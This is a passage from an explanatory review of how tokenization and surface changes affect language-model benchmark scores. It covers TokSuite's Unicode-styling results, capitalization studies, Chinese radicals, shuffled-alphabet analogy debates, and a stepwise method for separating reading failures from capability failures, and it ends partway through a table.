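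The benchmark contains about 5,000 multiple-choice items, which are variations on a small set of easy questions such as "The capital of France is". There are 40 general questions, translated into all five languages, as well as 20 questions in elementary mathematics and 44 in science and technology. At least 70% of the models answered each original question correctly. Native speakers then wrote the altered versions. The measure is relative loss,

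(A₀ − A₁) / A₀,

where A₀ is the accuracy on the original questions and A₁ is the accuracy on the altered ones. A model that falls from 95% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, has a relative loss of 74%.

Unicode styling caused the largest losses of any category, with an average of 53%. Thirteen of the 14 models lost between 51% and 61%. The other lost 11%, and it used the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual model from 2022. That tokenizer is the only one of the 14 that applies NFKC, which converts styled characters to plain ones. Three others apply NFC or NFD, which don't undo styling, and their models lost 51% to 58%.

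The XGLM model could simply have been more robust in general, but the results for individual styles rule this out:

| Style | Does NFKC undo it? | Loss, XGLM tokenizer | Average loss, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script letters | Yes | 2% | 59% |
| Full-width letters | Yes | 7% | 57% |
| Double-struck letters | Yes | 12% | 63% |
| Circled or bracketed letters | Partly | 19% | 67% |
| Added accents | No | 63% | 60% |
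| Spaces between letters | No | 61% | 64% |
| Hyphens between letters | No | 63% | 67% |
| Upside-down letters | No | 87% | 60% |

The model's advantage disappears whenever NFKC normalization cannot restore the text. This is strong evidence that the other models could have answered the questions in ordinary characters and failed because of the unusual ones.

NFKC replaces rare characters with common ones and many tokens with few. Because it removes both suspected causes at once, its effect doesn't show that fragmentation caused the failures. Two other results point towards rarity. Some tokenizers have separate tokens for certain styled letters, but their models still failed often. The model with ByT5's tokenizer, which uses one token per byte, lost 69% when the letters had spaces between them. Those spaces couldn't break up multi-letter tokens, so they only made the text longer and stranger.

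### What normalization costs

Removing styling also removes information. On mathematics and science questions with Unicode formatting, XGLM lost the most of the 14 models, 27% compared with an average of 19%. One reason could be that superscripts became ordinary digits. The tokenizer also collapses repeated spaces, which can distort diagrams.

On questions where emoji replaced words, such as the Japanese flag for "Japan", the model with XGLM's tokenizer lost 33% and the model with Aya's tokenizer lost 11%. XGLM's tokenizer turned the flag into an unknown token, while Aya's has a single token for it.

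However, coverage doesn't explain all the differences. GPT-2's tokenizer represents the flag with two tokens, one for J and one for P, and the model that uses it lost 26%. The model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, which falls back to bytes, lost 25%.

### Look-alikes, invisible characters and accents

Replacing Latin letters in English questions with look-alikes from other scripts hurt performance much less than styling did. Models lost 11% on average, with losses ranging from 3% to 28%. With about 40 questions, one extra wrong answer adds roughly three points to the loss, so many of the differences between tokenizers may be due to chance.

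Zero-width characters made almost no difference in Chinese, where average accuracy rose by 1%, but they lowered accuracy by 24% in Farsi. Farsi spelling uses some of these characters to control how letters join, so inserting one in the wrong place is similar to making a spelling mistake and may visibly change the text.

The effect of accents also depends on the language. Wrong accents in Italian lowered the models' performance by 10%. Adding the optional vowel marks to Farsi lowered it by 41%, even though the marks are correct and can make a word less ambiguous for a human reader. Most Farsi text omits them, so the models had probably seen few words written this way.

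Altıntaş and colleagues also report a loss of 49% for Chinese written in Pinyin, which uses Latin letters, with tone marks. Without tone marks, the loss was 60%. The Latin spelling therefore seems to have been the main obstacle, and the tone marks may even have helped.

### Which tokenizers were most robust

The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer had the smallest average loss across all categories, at 17%. TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, learned from English text alone. It also limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. For example, it has no separate token for "hello" with a space before it. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains the result.

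ByT5's tokenizer had a result of 22%, tied with three others. Its model was among the best on misspelled and noisy text, where changing a letter alters only a few bytes. It did no better than average on Unicode styling, with a loss of 53%.

These rankings need some caution, partly because the TokenMonster model also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions (76%, compared with an average of 84%), so it had less to lose before reaching the level of guessing. When the researchers trained the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer from three different random starting points, its average accuracy loss was 24%, 26% and 27%. Apart from TokenMonster's, the models' average losses range only from 22% to 27%, so their order means little. XGLM's advantage on styled text is far too large to dismiss as random variation.

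Training the models on the same number of tokens also meant training them on different amounts of text, with 100 gigabytes for the ByT5 model and 477 for the XGLM model. To test whether this mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on identical text, and their average loss was again 24%.

### Does scale help?

Model size had almost no effect on the loss from styled text. Models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, all with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and the same training, lost 57%, 59% and 60% respectively. Over all categories, the average loss was 26% for the two smaller models and 22% for the largest.

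Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or the amount of training. Their tests of existing models suggest a weaker conclusion. These base models from the Qwen3 family share a tokenizer with one of the 14 TokSuite models:

| Model | Loss on Unicode styling |
|---|---|
| TokSuite model with the Qwen3 tokenizer (1B) | 57% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52% |
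| Qwen3 4B | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% |
| Qwen3 14B | 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36% |

The loss nearly halved between the first model and Qwen3 8B, though both use the same tokenizer. A model can therefore learn to read much more styled text than the TokSuite models could with the same tokens. The Qwen models had far more training on different data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

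Calculating byte-by-byte probabilities from a token-based model also reduced the loss, from 57% to 35% for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. But that model's accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

TokSuite is better evidence about tokenizers than about current models. Its 14 models are small base models that chose among fixed options, without instructions or written reasoning. Many of its percentages rest on a few dozen questions. The tokenizers also differ in several ways, including vocabulary size, algorithm and training text, so the experiment can show that a tokenizer matters but not which part of it does. XGLM's results by style come closest to isolating one part.

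### Capital letters and fragmentation

Capitals could cause errors by splitting words into more tokens, or because of what the model has learned about the tokens they produce.

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed the capitalization of questions from three benchmarks, often writing the correct answer in one style and the rest of the prompt in another. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two multiple-choice benchmarks for the seven language models that answered without reasoning. The token counts are for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B.

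| Change | Extra tokens | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in lower case | −0.1% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Everything in capitals | 7.7% | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Correct answer in capitals, rest unchanged | 1.3% | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Correct answer in alternating capitals, rest unchanged | 4.4% | −4.7 | −11.4 |
| Correct answer in lower case, rest in alternating capitals | 21.4% | −0.2 | −4.3 |
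| Correct answer in capitals, rest in alternating capitals | 22.7% | +2.9 | 0.0 |

Writing everything in capitals had little effect, which agrees with Cho and colleagues' finding that capitalisation led to no more violations than repeating the same input. Alternating capitals in the correct answer lowered scores far more than full capitals did, although they added fewer tokens. The losses varied widely between models. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.7% to 43.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B lost less than one percentage point.

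Fragmentation doesn't predict the size of the effect. The two changes that added more than 20% to the token count did less harm than one that added 4.4%.

But the results of these multiple-choice tests are hard to use as evidence about reading, because the unusual style often marks the correct option. If only that option is in capitals, a model can choose it because it stands out, without solving the problem. Alternating capitals could instead make a model avoid the option. Applying the style to a randomly chosen option would separate these effects from any difficulty in reading the words.

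Dillitzer and colleagues argue that the losses don't depend on the tokenizer, because they occurred in models whose tokenizers split words differently. The tokenizers do differ on ordinary capitals. "RUNNING" is one token for Gemma 2, two for Llama 3 and three for Mistral. But all five tokenizers in their comparison of non-reasoning models split "RuNnInG" into the same five pieces: Ru, N, n, In and G. In their examples, the tokenizers therefore differ least on alternating capitals, the style that did the most damage.

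The researchers also examined sentences in which changing the capitals did not split words into more tokens. The words with changed capitals still received more of the model's attention, by 2.35 percentage points for alternating capitals and 0.54 for ordinary capitals. This is good evidence that capitals affect attention by themselves. The test did not measure accuracy, so it provides little evidence about errors.

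In a separate test, which serves as a rough reading check, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the word in a sentence that received its "primary focus". It named the target word 12.6% of the time when the word was in normal type, 92.6% when it was in capitals and 81.8% when it was in alternating capitals. The model could evidently pick out and copy most of the words in alternating capitals, although copying a word doesn't require understanding it.

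Dillitzer and colleagues' accuracy results can't support their conclusion that reasoning protects models from these effects. The two reasoning models scored 3.7% and 0.3% on the original MMLU-Pro questions, well below chance. Something other than capitals must have prevented them from giving usable answers, and unusual capitals could lower such scores only slightly.

### What this leaves for tokenization to explain

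TokSuite offers a better comparison, because its models differ only in their tokenizers and its design did not single out the correct answer. The 14 models scored 14% lower on average when the text was capitalized. The changes ranged from a 32% loss with XGLM's tokenizer to a 3% gain with TokenMonster's, which represents words in lower case. This suggests that the tokenizer affects how well a small model handles capitals, although each figure is again based on few questions.

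An evaluator could measure the effect of fragmentation directly through retokenization. The tokenizer splits "RuNnInG" into five pieces, so the evaluator could give the model "running" in lower case, split at the same points (ru, n, n, in, g). If accuracy fell as much as with alternating capitals, fragmentation would be enough to explain the loss. Any additional loss with the capitals would have to come from the capitals themselves or from the rarity of the spelling.

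Fragmentation probably explains only part of the loss in stronger models, since Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its accuracy when Zheng and colleagues split prompts into single characters.

### When capitals carry meaning

Changing capitals can also change a text's meaning. One of TokSuite's questions asks what "Apple" is in the sentence "I work at Apple", with "company" and "fruit" among the options. The capital is a clue to the answer, and lower case removes it. Capitals also distinguish "US" from "us", and a megawatt (MW) from a milliwatt (mW), which is a billion times smaller. In many programming languages, names that differ only in capitals refer to different variables.

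Capitals can also carry tone. People use them for emphasis, which may be why models favoured answers in capitals. People online use alternating capitals to repeat a claim mockingly, so a model may have learned to treat text in this style as something the writer rejects. If so, a lower score for answers in alternating capitals would reflect a reasonable reading of the style.

A fairer test of a capability would use one style for the whole question and all the options, and leave out questions whose meaning depends on capitals. It could also include an instruction that capitals don't matter.

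### Chinese characters and misleading tokens

Splitting text into more tokens may cause errors, but Chinese characters show that it can also preserve useful information. They also show that a model may draw the wrong conclusion from common tokens.

Most Chinese characters contain a component called a semantic radical, which often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎) both contain the "grass" radical. Unicode arranged Chinese characters by radical, so those with the same radical often start with the same bytes in UTF-8. GPT-4's tokenizer splits each of these two characters into two tokens, and the first token is the same for both.

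The match between tokens and radicals is imperfect, so their influences can be separated. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether two characters had the same radical. Some pairs shared only a radical, some only their first token, some both, and some neither. For GPT-4o, "camel" (骆) and "tailbone" (骶) start with the same token, but "camel" contains the "horse" radical and "tailbone" the "bone" radical.

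The table shows how much each factor raised the probability of a "Yes", after adjusting for the other factor and for how similar the characters are in meaning.

| Model | Same first token | Same radical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 points | 57 points |
| GPT-4o | 54 points | 37 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 points | 19 points |

All three models showed some knowledge of radicals, but shared tokens also led them to wrong answers. GPT-4o and Llama were more likely to answer "Yes" when two characters shared only a token than when they shared only a radical. Haslett points out that their tokenizers split fewer characters than GPT-4's, so their tests contained rarer characters. The result therefore doesn't mean that they were more prone to this error than GPT-4.

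A question about radicals may encourage a model to rely on parts of characters, so Haslett also asked for ratings of similarity in meaning, from 1 to 5, without mentioning radicals. A shared first token raised the ratings by 0.26 to 0.74 points, even though the text and its tokenization were ordinary.

In two further experiments, Haslett compared characters that have their own token with ones that the tokenizer splits into three single bytes. The models were less accurate on the single-token characters, both when they judged radicals and when they picked the odd one out of a group. This is surprising because characters with their own token tend to be more common, so a model has more opportunities to learn about them. However, when a character is a single token, the model doesn't see the bytes that hint at the radical.

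The result means that a low token count can't be used as evidence that a model can read a text well. It applies to tasks in which the radical matters, so it doesn't show that splitting characters improves a model's understanding of Chinese in general.

The problem also occurs outside Chinese. Haslett found that the same three models made systematic errors when grouping words in 12 European languages if the final token did not match the grammatical ending. An evaluator who asks a model to sort words by their endings should therefore include words that share an ending but not a final token, and vice versa.

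## Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver works out how one string of letters has changed and changes another string in the same way. GPT-3 solved many of these puzzles in the normal alphabet but did much worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Both sides of the dispute that followed investigated whether the reasoning had failed or the new puzzles had added some other demand. Fragmentation can't explain much of the drop, because spaces separate the letters and reordering the alphabet doesn't change how a tokenizer splits them. But a shuffled alphabet is rarer than the normal one, and puzzles that use it may take more work to solve.

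### The same puzzle in two alphabets

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? The last letter has moved one place along the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m.

The shuffled version comes with its own alphabet. Its first 13 letters are x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the other 13 are a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

If b f z t becomes b f z n, what should p d i c become? In this alphabet, b, f, z and t are consecutive and n comes straight after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. The rule is the same as in the ordinary alphabet, but the solver has to take the order from the list instead of from memory.

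These puzzles have no strictly correct answer. Someone could read the first one as "replace the last letter with e" and answer i j k e. The studies below all count the more abstract answer as correct.

### The claim and the first challenge

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 UCLA students puzzles with six kinds of change to a string of letters: moving a letter forwards, moving one backwards, extending the string, removing a repeated letter, replacing a misplaced letter, and sorting. Some puzzles had complications, such as a target string with every letter doubled. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired the ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

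Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that such puzzles appear on web pages and may have been in GPT-3's training data. They shuffled the alphabet and made the steps larger, so that x y l k became x y l b, where b comes two places after k in the shuffled order. The 121 students they tested did about as well as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change.

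GPT-3 still did well at sorting and at removing a repeated letter. Both tasks use only letters already in the puzzle, and removing a repeat doesn't depend on alphabetical order. GPT-3 could evidently read the letters and follow the format, so it seems to have had trouble using the order of the new alphabet.

Even in the normal alphabet, steps of two significantly lowered GPT-3's accuracy on every kind of change except removing a repeat.

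Hodel and West checked whether GPT-3 could process a shuffled alphabet by giving it the same puzzles with steps of one. They set a lenient standard, requiring only 30% of the original accuracy, and GPT-3 met it on every kind of change except moving a letter backwards.

### What the comprehension checks found

A stricter check comes from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, who tested models on 11 tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9. A model might fail an altered task only because it ignored the new rule. To detect this, they added a simpler question g whose answer depends on the rule:

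g(x) under the new rule ≠ g(x) under the usual rule.

For base 9, Wu and colleagues asked for the next whole number. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10, so the answer shows which base the model is using. The number after 14 is 15 in both bases, so asking for it would not distinguish them. They describe these checks as tests of surface understanding and acknowledge that they relied on intuition to decide what counts as simpler.

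Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, adapted the idea to letter strings. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and two more from non-letter symbols. For each alphabet, they asked models which letter came after a given letter and which came before. They then gave the models single-step analogies with no complications.

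Their later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), extended the work to 263 people and harder puzzles. The check scores below are for pairs with at least one moved letter. The last column averages scores on the simple analogies over all alphabets, including the normal one.

| | Next letter | Previous letter | Simple analogies |
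|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | not tested | 75.4% |
| GPT-3 | 82% | not tested | 48.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 75% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% | 45.2% |

People's accuracy on the simple analogies stayed fairly constant across alphabets. The models' accuracy fell with shuffled alphabets and fell sharply again with symbols, although GPT-4 answered every check on the symbols correctly. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models understood the new alphabets but lacked robust analogical reasoning.

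The contrast with people is clearest on the easiest puzzles. On puzzles with one complication, people averaged 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%, and people also did much worse with symbols than with letters.

### What a passed check leaves open

Lewis and Mitchell were right to score the moved letters separately. When only two letters had moved, 147 of the 175 pairs of neighbouring letters were still in their normal order, so a model that ignored the new alphabet would have passed most of the check.

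GPT-3.5 did worst at naming the previous letter when the alphabet was almost normal. It was right for 49% of the affected pairs when two letters had moved, compared with 92% when ten had. This would make sense if the familiar order interfered with the model's use of the list in the prompt, though GPT-3's scores for the next letter show no such trend. Some of GPT-3's and GPT-4's wrong answers to the analogies also followed the normal alphabet instead of the one provided.

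A model that can find a neighbouring letter might still fail a longer problem because small errors add up. Solving p d i c could involve about eight comparisons between neighbours, four in the example and four in the target. If GPT-4 got each one right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right 78% of the time (0.97⁸). Its average was 45%, much lower than this explanation predicts.

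Errors may also become more likely as a task gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 models replace every letter of a string with the next one. One of the curves it compares with their accuracy on N letters is

e^(−aN − bN²).

If errors were independent, there would be only the first term. The second term makes accuracy fall faster, but the analogies use strings of only four or five letters, so this effect probably explains little of the gap.

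The check also doesn't test whether a model can recognise the relation between two letters. "What comes after t?" gives both the letter and the relation, while in the analogy the solver sees t turn into n and has to notice that n is the next letter. A model could pass the check by finding t in the list and copying what follows. Asking "Is n the letter after t?" would test recognition more directly.

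Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, found that the check explains some models' failures but not others'. They gave simple puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models, using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of keyboard symbols. Average accuracy was as follows:

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
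|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

When the researchers asked directly for nearby letters or symbols, Llama had trouble only with the symbols, where its performance on analogies also fell sharply. It could therefore have failed those analogies because it couldn't use the list. Claude found neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, yet it got worse at the analogies, so it must have had some other difficulty.

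All four models could apply a rule such as "repeat the last symbol" in every alphabet. This is a good matched control because it uses the same symbols but does not depend on their order, and it shows that the models could read and write the symbols. The Greek results are harder to interpret because people saw Greek letters, while the models received names such as "alpha", which a tokenizer may split differently from single letters. The models also had at most ten tokens for each answer, too few for written reasoning.

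### Counting and code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled puzzles require solvers to convert letters into positions, which means counting along a list. Language models were known to count badly, so they might fail the puzzles even if they could reason by analogy. The researchers tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python code, using puzzles with steps of one and two. The human baseline came from 99 people for single steps and 97 for double steps.

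In the published version of the reply (Webb et al., 2025), GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles without code. When it could run code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's (P = 0.92). The system with code also wrote out its reasoning, which could have helped by itself, but two controls suggest that most of the gain came from the code. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, it scored 22.5%. Ordinary GPT-4 improved somewhat when they let it reason step by step, but it still scored well below both people and the system with code.

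Memorised puzzles are unlikely to explain the model's performance, because it did about equally well in an alphabet the researchers invented for the test.

In the preprint, the model attempted 120 puzzles with code, 20 of each kind, and got 70 right, but its accuracy varied widely between kinds. Some of its errors followed a valid but less abstract rule.

| Change to the string | Errors in 20 puzzles | Errors that fit another valid rule |
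|---|---|---|
| Move the last letter forwards | 1 | 0 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 2 | 1 |
| Move the first letter backwards | 4 | 0 |
| Extend the string | 9 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 14 | 6 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 20 | 16 |

All nine errors in extending a string occurred with steps of two. In each case, the model wrongly assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step in the example. It did measure the step with code in the only puzzle of this type that it solved. This is some of the best evidence for Webb and colleagues' explanation because it links success to the operation they suspected, but it comes from only ten puzzles.

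They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances between −2 and 2, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on Lewis and Mitchell's checks, but the two studies used different versions of the model, different alphabets and different questions. Copying the letter after t requires finding one place in a list, while naming a distance requires comparing two places and expressing the result as a number.

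### Did the code remove a demand or supply part of the ability?

Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that solvers need to know the letters' positions, because a solver can see that n follows t without knowing that b is the sixth letter. In their view, the shuffled alphabet tests whether a solver has a general concept of "next", and arithmetic on positions goes against the purpose of the puzzles.

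Their argument is convincing for single steps, because a solver can find each letter in the list and look at its neighbour, and GPT-4 could do this when asked. Counting is a better explanation for double steps, which require skipping a letter. Even there, people and models don't face the same demand, since people can follow the list by eye, as Millière and Rathkopf note.

A published transcript shows how the model used code on the puzzle q a h v → q a h m, with k w b f as the target. It wrote code to look up the letters' positions, counting from zero, and got 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. It identified that the last number had risen by two, then used code to move f two places along, which gave k w b t.

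Python looked up the letters' positions, a mechanical step that could fairly count as an auxiliary demand. GPT-4 used positions without being told to, and it found the rule itself. The result is good evidence that the model could do more than recall familiar puzzles, but weaker evidence that it could recognise "next" in an unfamiliar order, because the code had converted the letters to ordinary numbers, whose order the model already knew.

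Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve new problems by turning them into familiar ones, a process called re-representation. Their 2022 paper had recommended letter strings as a test of this process. The 2025 review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* lists re-representation among the processes that Lewis and Mitchell's results call into question. If re-representation is part of analogical reasoning, GPT-4 showed some of that ability, but only when it had a suitable tool.

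Wu and colleagues discuss a similar problem with melodies. A musician asked to name a note in an unusual key may recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it. This extra step makes the task harder, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the musician's knowledge is tied to one key. But needing the extra step may be a sign that the musician depends on the familiar version.

An experiment without code could narrow the disagreement. One prompt would list each letter's position (b = 6, f = 7), and another would list each letter's successor (b → f, f → z) with no numbers. If GPT-4 solved the single-step puzzles with either list, its main difficulty was probably looking up the order of the letters. If only the positions helped, GPT-4 was relying heavily on the familiar order of the numbers.

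### Evidence from newer studies

Webb and colleagues called for research on the mechanisms inside models because test scores alone can't settle the question. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) describes a three-stage process in which early layers turn tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to each other, middle layers continue the pattern in those variables, and late layers convert the result back into a token.

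*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) looked for this process in two models as they solved letter-string puzzles in the normal alphabet. With two worked examples, both models largely solved the puzzles that moved a letter forwards. Puzzles that moved a letter backwards were harder. On these, Gemma, one of the two models, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, but always got the unchanged last letter right. Because moving backwards can be difficult even in the normal alphabet, an evaluator should compare each kind of change with its own normal-alphabet baseline before attributing errors to the shuffled order.

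None of the studies with unfamiliar alphabets tested a model trained to reason before answering, and Lewis and Mitchell left such models to future work. Step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4 only a little. But reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones on most of Hou and colleagues' character-level tasks, so GPT-4's failures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

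## How to tell a reading failure from a capability failure

When a model's score falls after a surface change, eight steps can help narrow down the cause. Those that take the least work come first because they sometimes show that there is nothing to explain. The last column is for models that a company offers only through a service that takes in text and returns text.

| Step | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | If the model is only a service |
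|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the correct answer stays the same | A wrong answer key | Every cause inside the model | No difference |
| 2. Measure the change in tokens | Lost characters | Whether the new tokens caused the loss | Use a published tokenizer or the service's token counts |
| 3. Repeat the original items | Random variation | Why the change matters | Test both versions on the same day, in case the model changes |
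| 4. Run a reading check | A general inability to read the changed text | Misreading during the task itself | Ask in a new conversation |
| 5. Run a recovery test | A lack of the capability in every format | Whether the conversion did part of the task | No difference |
| 6. Add matched controls | Length, strangeness or extra steps, one at a time | Any difference the control doesn't match | No difference |
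| 7. Change the tokens but not the text | Effects of the visible text | Whether the model misread the tokens or only found them unfamiliar | Use separators, or test an open model |
| 8. Repeat with other tokenizers | A quirk of one tokenizer | Other differences between the models | Compare models from several companies |

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator takes 200 arithmetic word problems and rewrites their numbers in Devanagari digits, so 48 becomes ४८. The model is allowed to answer in ordinary digits. It solves 180 of the original problems and 120 of the rewritten ones.

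### Checking the test before the model

If a change is reversible, software can convert the new text back and compare it with the original. Checking typing errors and paraphrases requires reading the text. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes an automatic method that first checks whether the new text implies the original, then has a language model judge whether the content and answer are intact. The judge could also misread the changed text, so a person should review a sample.

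Skipping this step can make results hard to interpret. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* swapped neighbouring characters in 10% of words and treated the meaning as unchanged. But changing 48 to 84 changes the problem. Of the mathematics problems that models had solved in their original form, they failed 77% when a swap hit a number and 33% otherwise. The paper's explanation is that a number, unlike most words, can't be inferred from its surroundings. Some of the "failures" may also have been correct answers to the altered problem.

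A few very easy items can reveal unclear instructions. Before its main test of spatial reasoning, *Spatial-IQ* (2026) gave models simple cases, such as a single object, and treated any mistake as a defect in the prompt. In the Devanagari example, the evaluator could ask for २ + ३ (2 + 3). A wrong answer would mean that the model misunderstood the instructions or couldn't read the digits, so longer problems would probably reveal little about its arithmetic.

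The next step is to count the tokens in both versions and see how many of the original tokens remain. Altıntaş and colleagues measure fragmentation by the average number of tokens per word and by the share of words that need more than one. These figures describe the change but don't establish its effect, and they did not explain which TokSuite models were most robust. It also helps to decode the tokens back into text. The tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly brackets, so code that contains them cannot fairly test T5's programming skill.

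Repeating the original items shows how much the results vary by chance. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times, and the highest and lowest scores differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. But a stable total can hide many changes in individual answers, because gains and losses cancel out. If a second run of the 200 original problems gives 179 correct answers, with six problems lost and five gained, random variation can't explain a net loss of 60.

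Empty replies and refusals need their own rule. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), a study of models that transcribe images, compared only the documents that a model had processed successfully in all four versions. Otherwise, one version's score might look better because the hardest documents had dropped out. An evaluator who does this should also report how many items dropped out, since a change that causes refusals has had an effect.

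### Reading checks and recovery tests

For the Devanagari problems, a tester could check reading by asking the model to rewrite each problem's numbers in ordinary digits. The content must be hard to guess, or the model may pass by writing something plausible. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that transcribe Ancient Greek, altered the text before turning it into images. A model that reads the page should copy the altered strings, while one that relies on its knowledge of Greek will "correct" them into real words.

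The check also has to cover enough of what the task requires. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 on grids of digits with one cell missing. When the missing cell could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 had correctly located the missing cell in all nine trials of a reading check. But nine trials are very few, and a model with a 72% chance of success on each would pass them all about one time in 20 (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). All nine trials also used the same simple grid.

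In a recovery test, it matters whether the model or the evaluator's software converts the text. If the software restores the exact original, the model receives the same problem again and should get the same score. In the typing-error study, the researchers replaced the tokens of misspelled words with the correct ones, and accuracy returned to its original level in all four models. They acknowledge that the method guarantees this result, but also conclude from it that the models' reasoning was intact. The test can't support that conclusion, because it removed the errors whose effect on reasoning was in question.

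The test is more informative if the model converts the text itself, as GPT-3.5 did when it added commas before solving a sum. The evaluator can also keep the changed text and add help, such as a key to the digits.

The conversion needs its own score because it can introduce errors. In the typing-error study, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote misspelled passages before answering yes-or-no questions about them, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 13%. The researchers found that it had changed content the questions depended on. Since random guessing would give about 50%, many of its replies may not have been usable answers. On mathematics problems with keyboard errors, the same method recovered half of the lost accuracy. A failed recovery test is therefore evidence about the capability only if the conversion was correct.

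Converting the input may do part of the task. One way to check is to ask whether a program without the capability could do the conversion. A lookup table can turn ४८ into 48 but can't add, so converting digits does none of the arithmetic. But spacing out the letters of a word does part of a counting task. This check doesn't settle every case, such as using code to look up positions in a shuffled alphabet.

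### Controls for length, strangeness and tokens

Uzan and Pinter object that separators add noise and length, but so do most reading aids. A control can account for this by adding the same noise and length without the suspected benefit, as Singh and Strouse did by putting separators in the wrong places.

A control is useful only if it reproduces the loss it is meant to explain. In the typing-error study, the researchers compared misspelled mathematics problems with problems that they had padded with neutral words to about the same number of tokens. They gave 500 problems to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

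| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| Added fillers such as "um" | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swapped characters | 62 | 68.2% |

The researchers conclude that fragmentation, not length, causes the loss. But keyboard errors lowered accuracy by only two points more than padding did, a difference of 10 problems. Swapped characters fragmented the text as much as keyboard errors did, yet lowered accuracy less than padding. In the study's main experiment, the same model lost 18 points to keyboard errors and 28 to swapped characters at the same error rate, so the control reproduced only a small part of the effect.

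Another comparison in the study is more useful, although it used only 100 problems per version. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of the original mathematics problems, 79% of those with swapped characters and 93% of those with errors typical of scanning software. The scanning errors fragmented the text about three times as much as the swaps did. Fragmentation alone therefore can't predict the loss in accuracy, though the swaps may again have changed some of the numbers in the problems.

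If the model's weights are open, the evaluator can change the tokens without changing the text. Most services don't allow this. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so Singh and Strouse used commas to move the token boundaries. The evaluator can also test an open model with the same tokenizer, but the result applies to the closed model only by analogy.

Evaluators who see only a model's answers are also limited in what they can conclude about the cause of a failure. In the typing-error study, keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning spreads errors that begin with tokenization. They had no access to the model's internal activity, so they couldn't test this explanation.

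Testing several models can rule out a quirk of one tokenizer as the whole cause of a loss, if the loss appears in models that split the text very differently. When only some models show the loss, the tokenizer is just one of many possible reasons. Altıntaş and colleagues warn against attributing differences between Qwen 3 and Llama 3 to their tokenizers, because the models also differ in training data, training length and design.

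### Dividing the lost answers by whether the model read the text

In the invented example, the model copies the numbers correctly for 140 of the 200 changed problems and misreads at least one number in the other 60. Its scores on the two groups are as follows:

| Result of the reading check | Problems | Solved in ordinary digits | Solved in Devanagari digits | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
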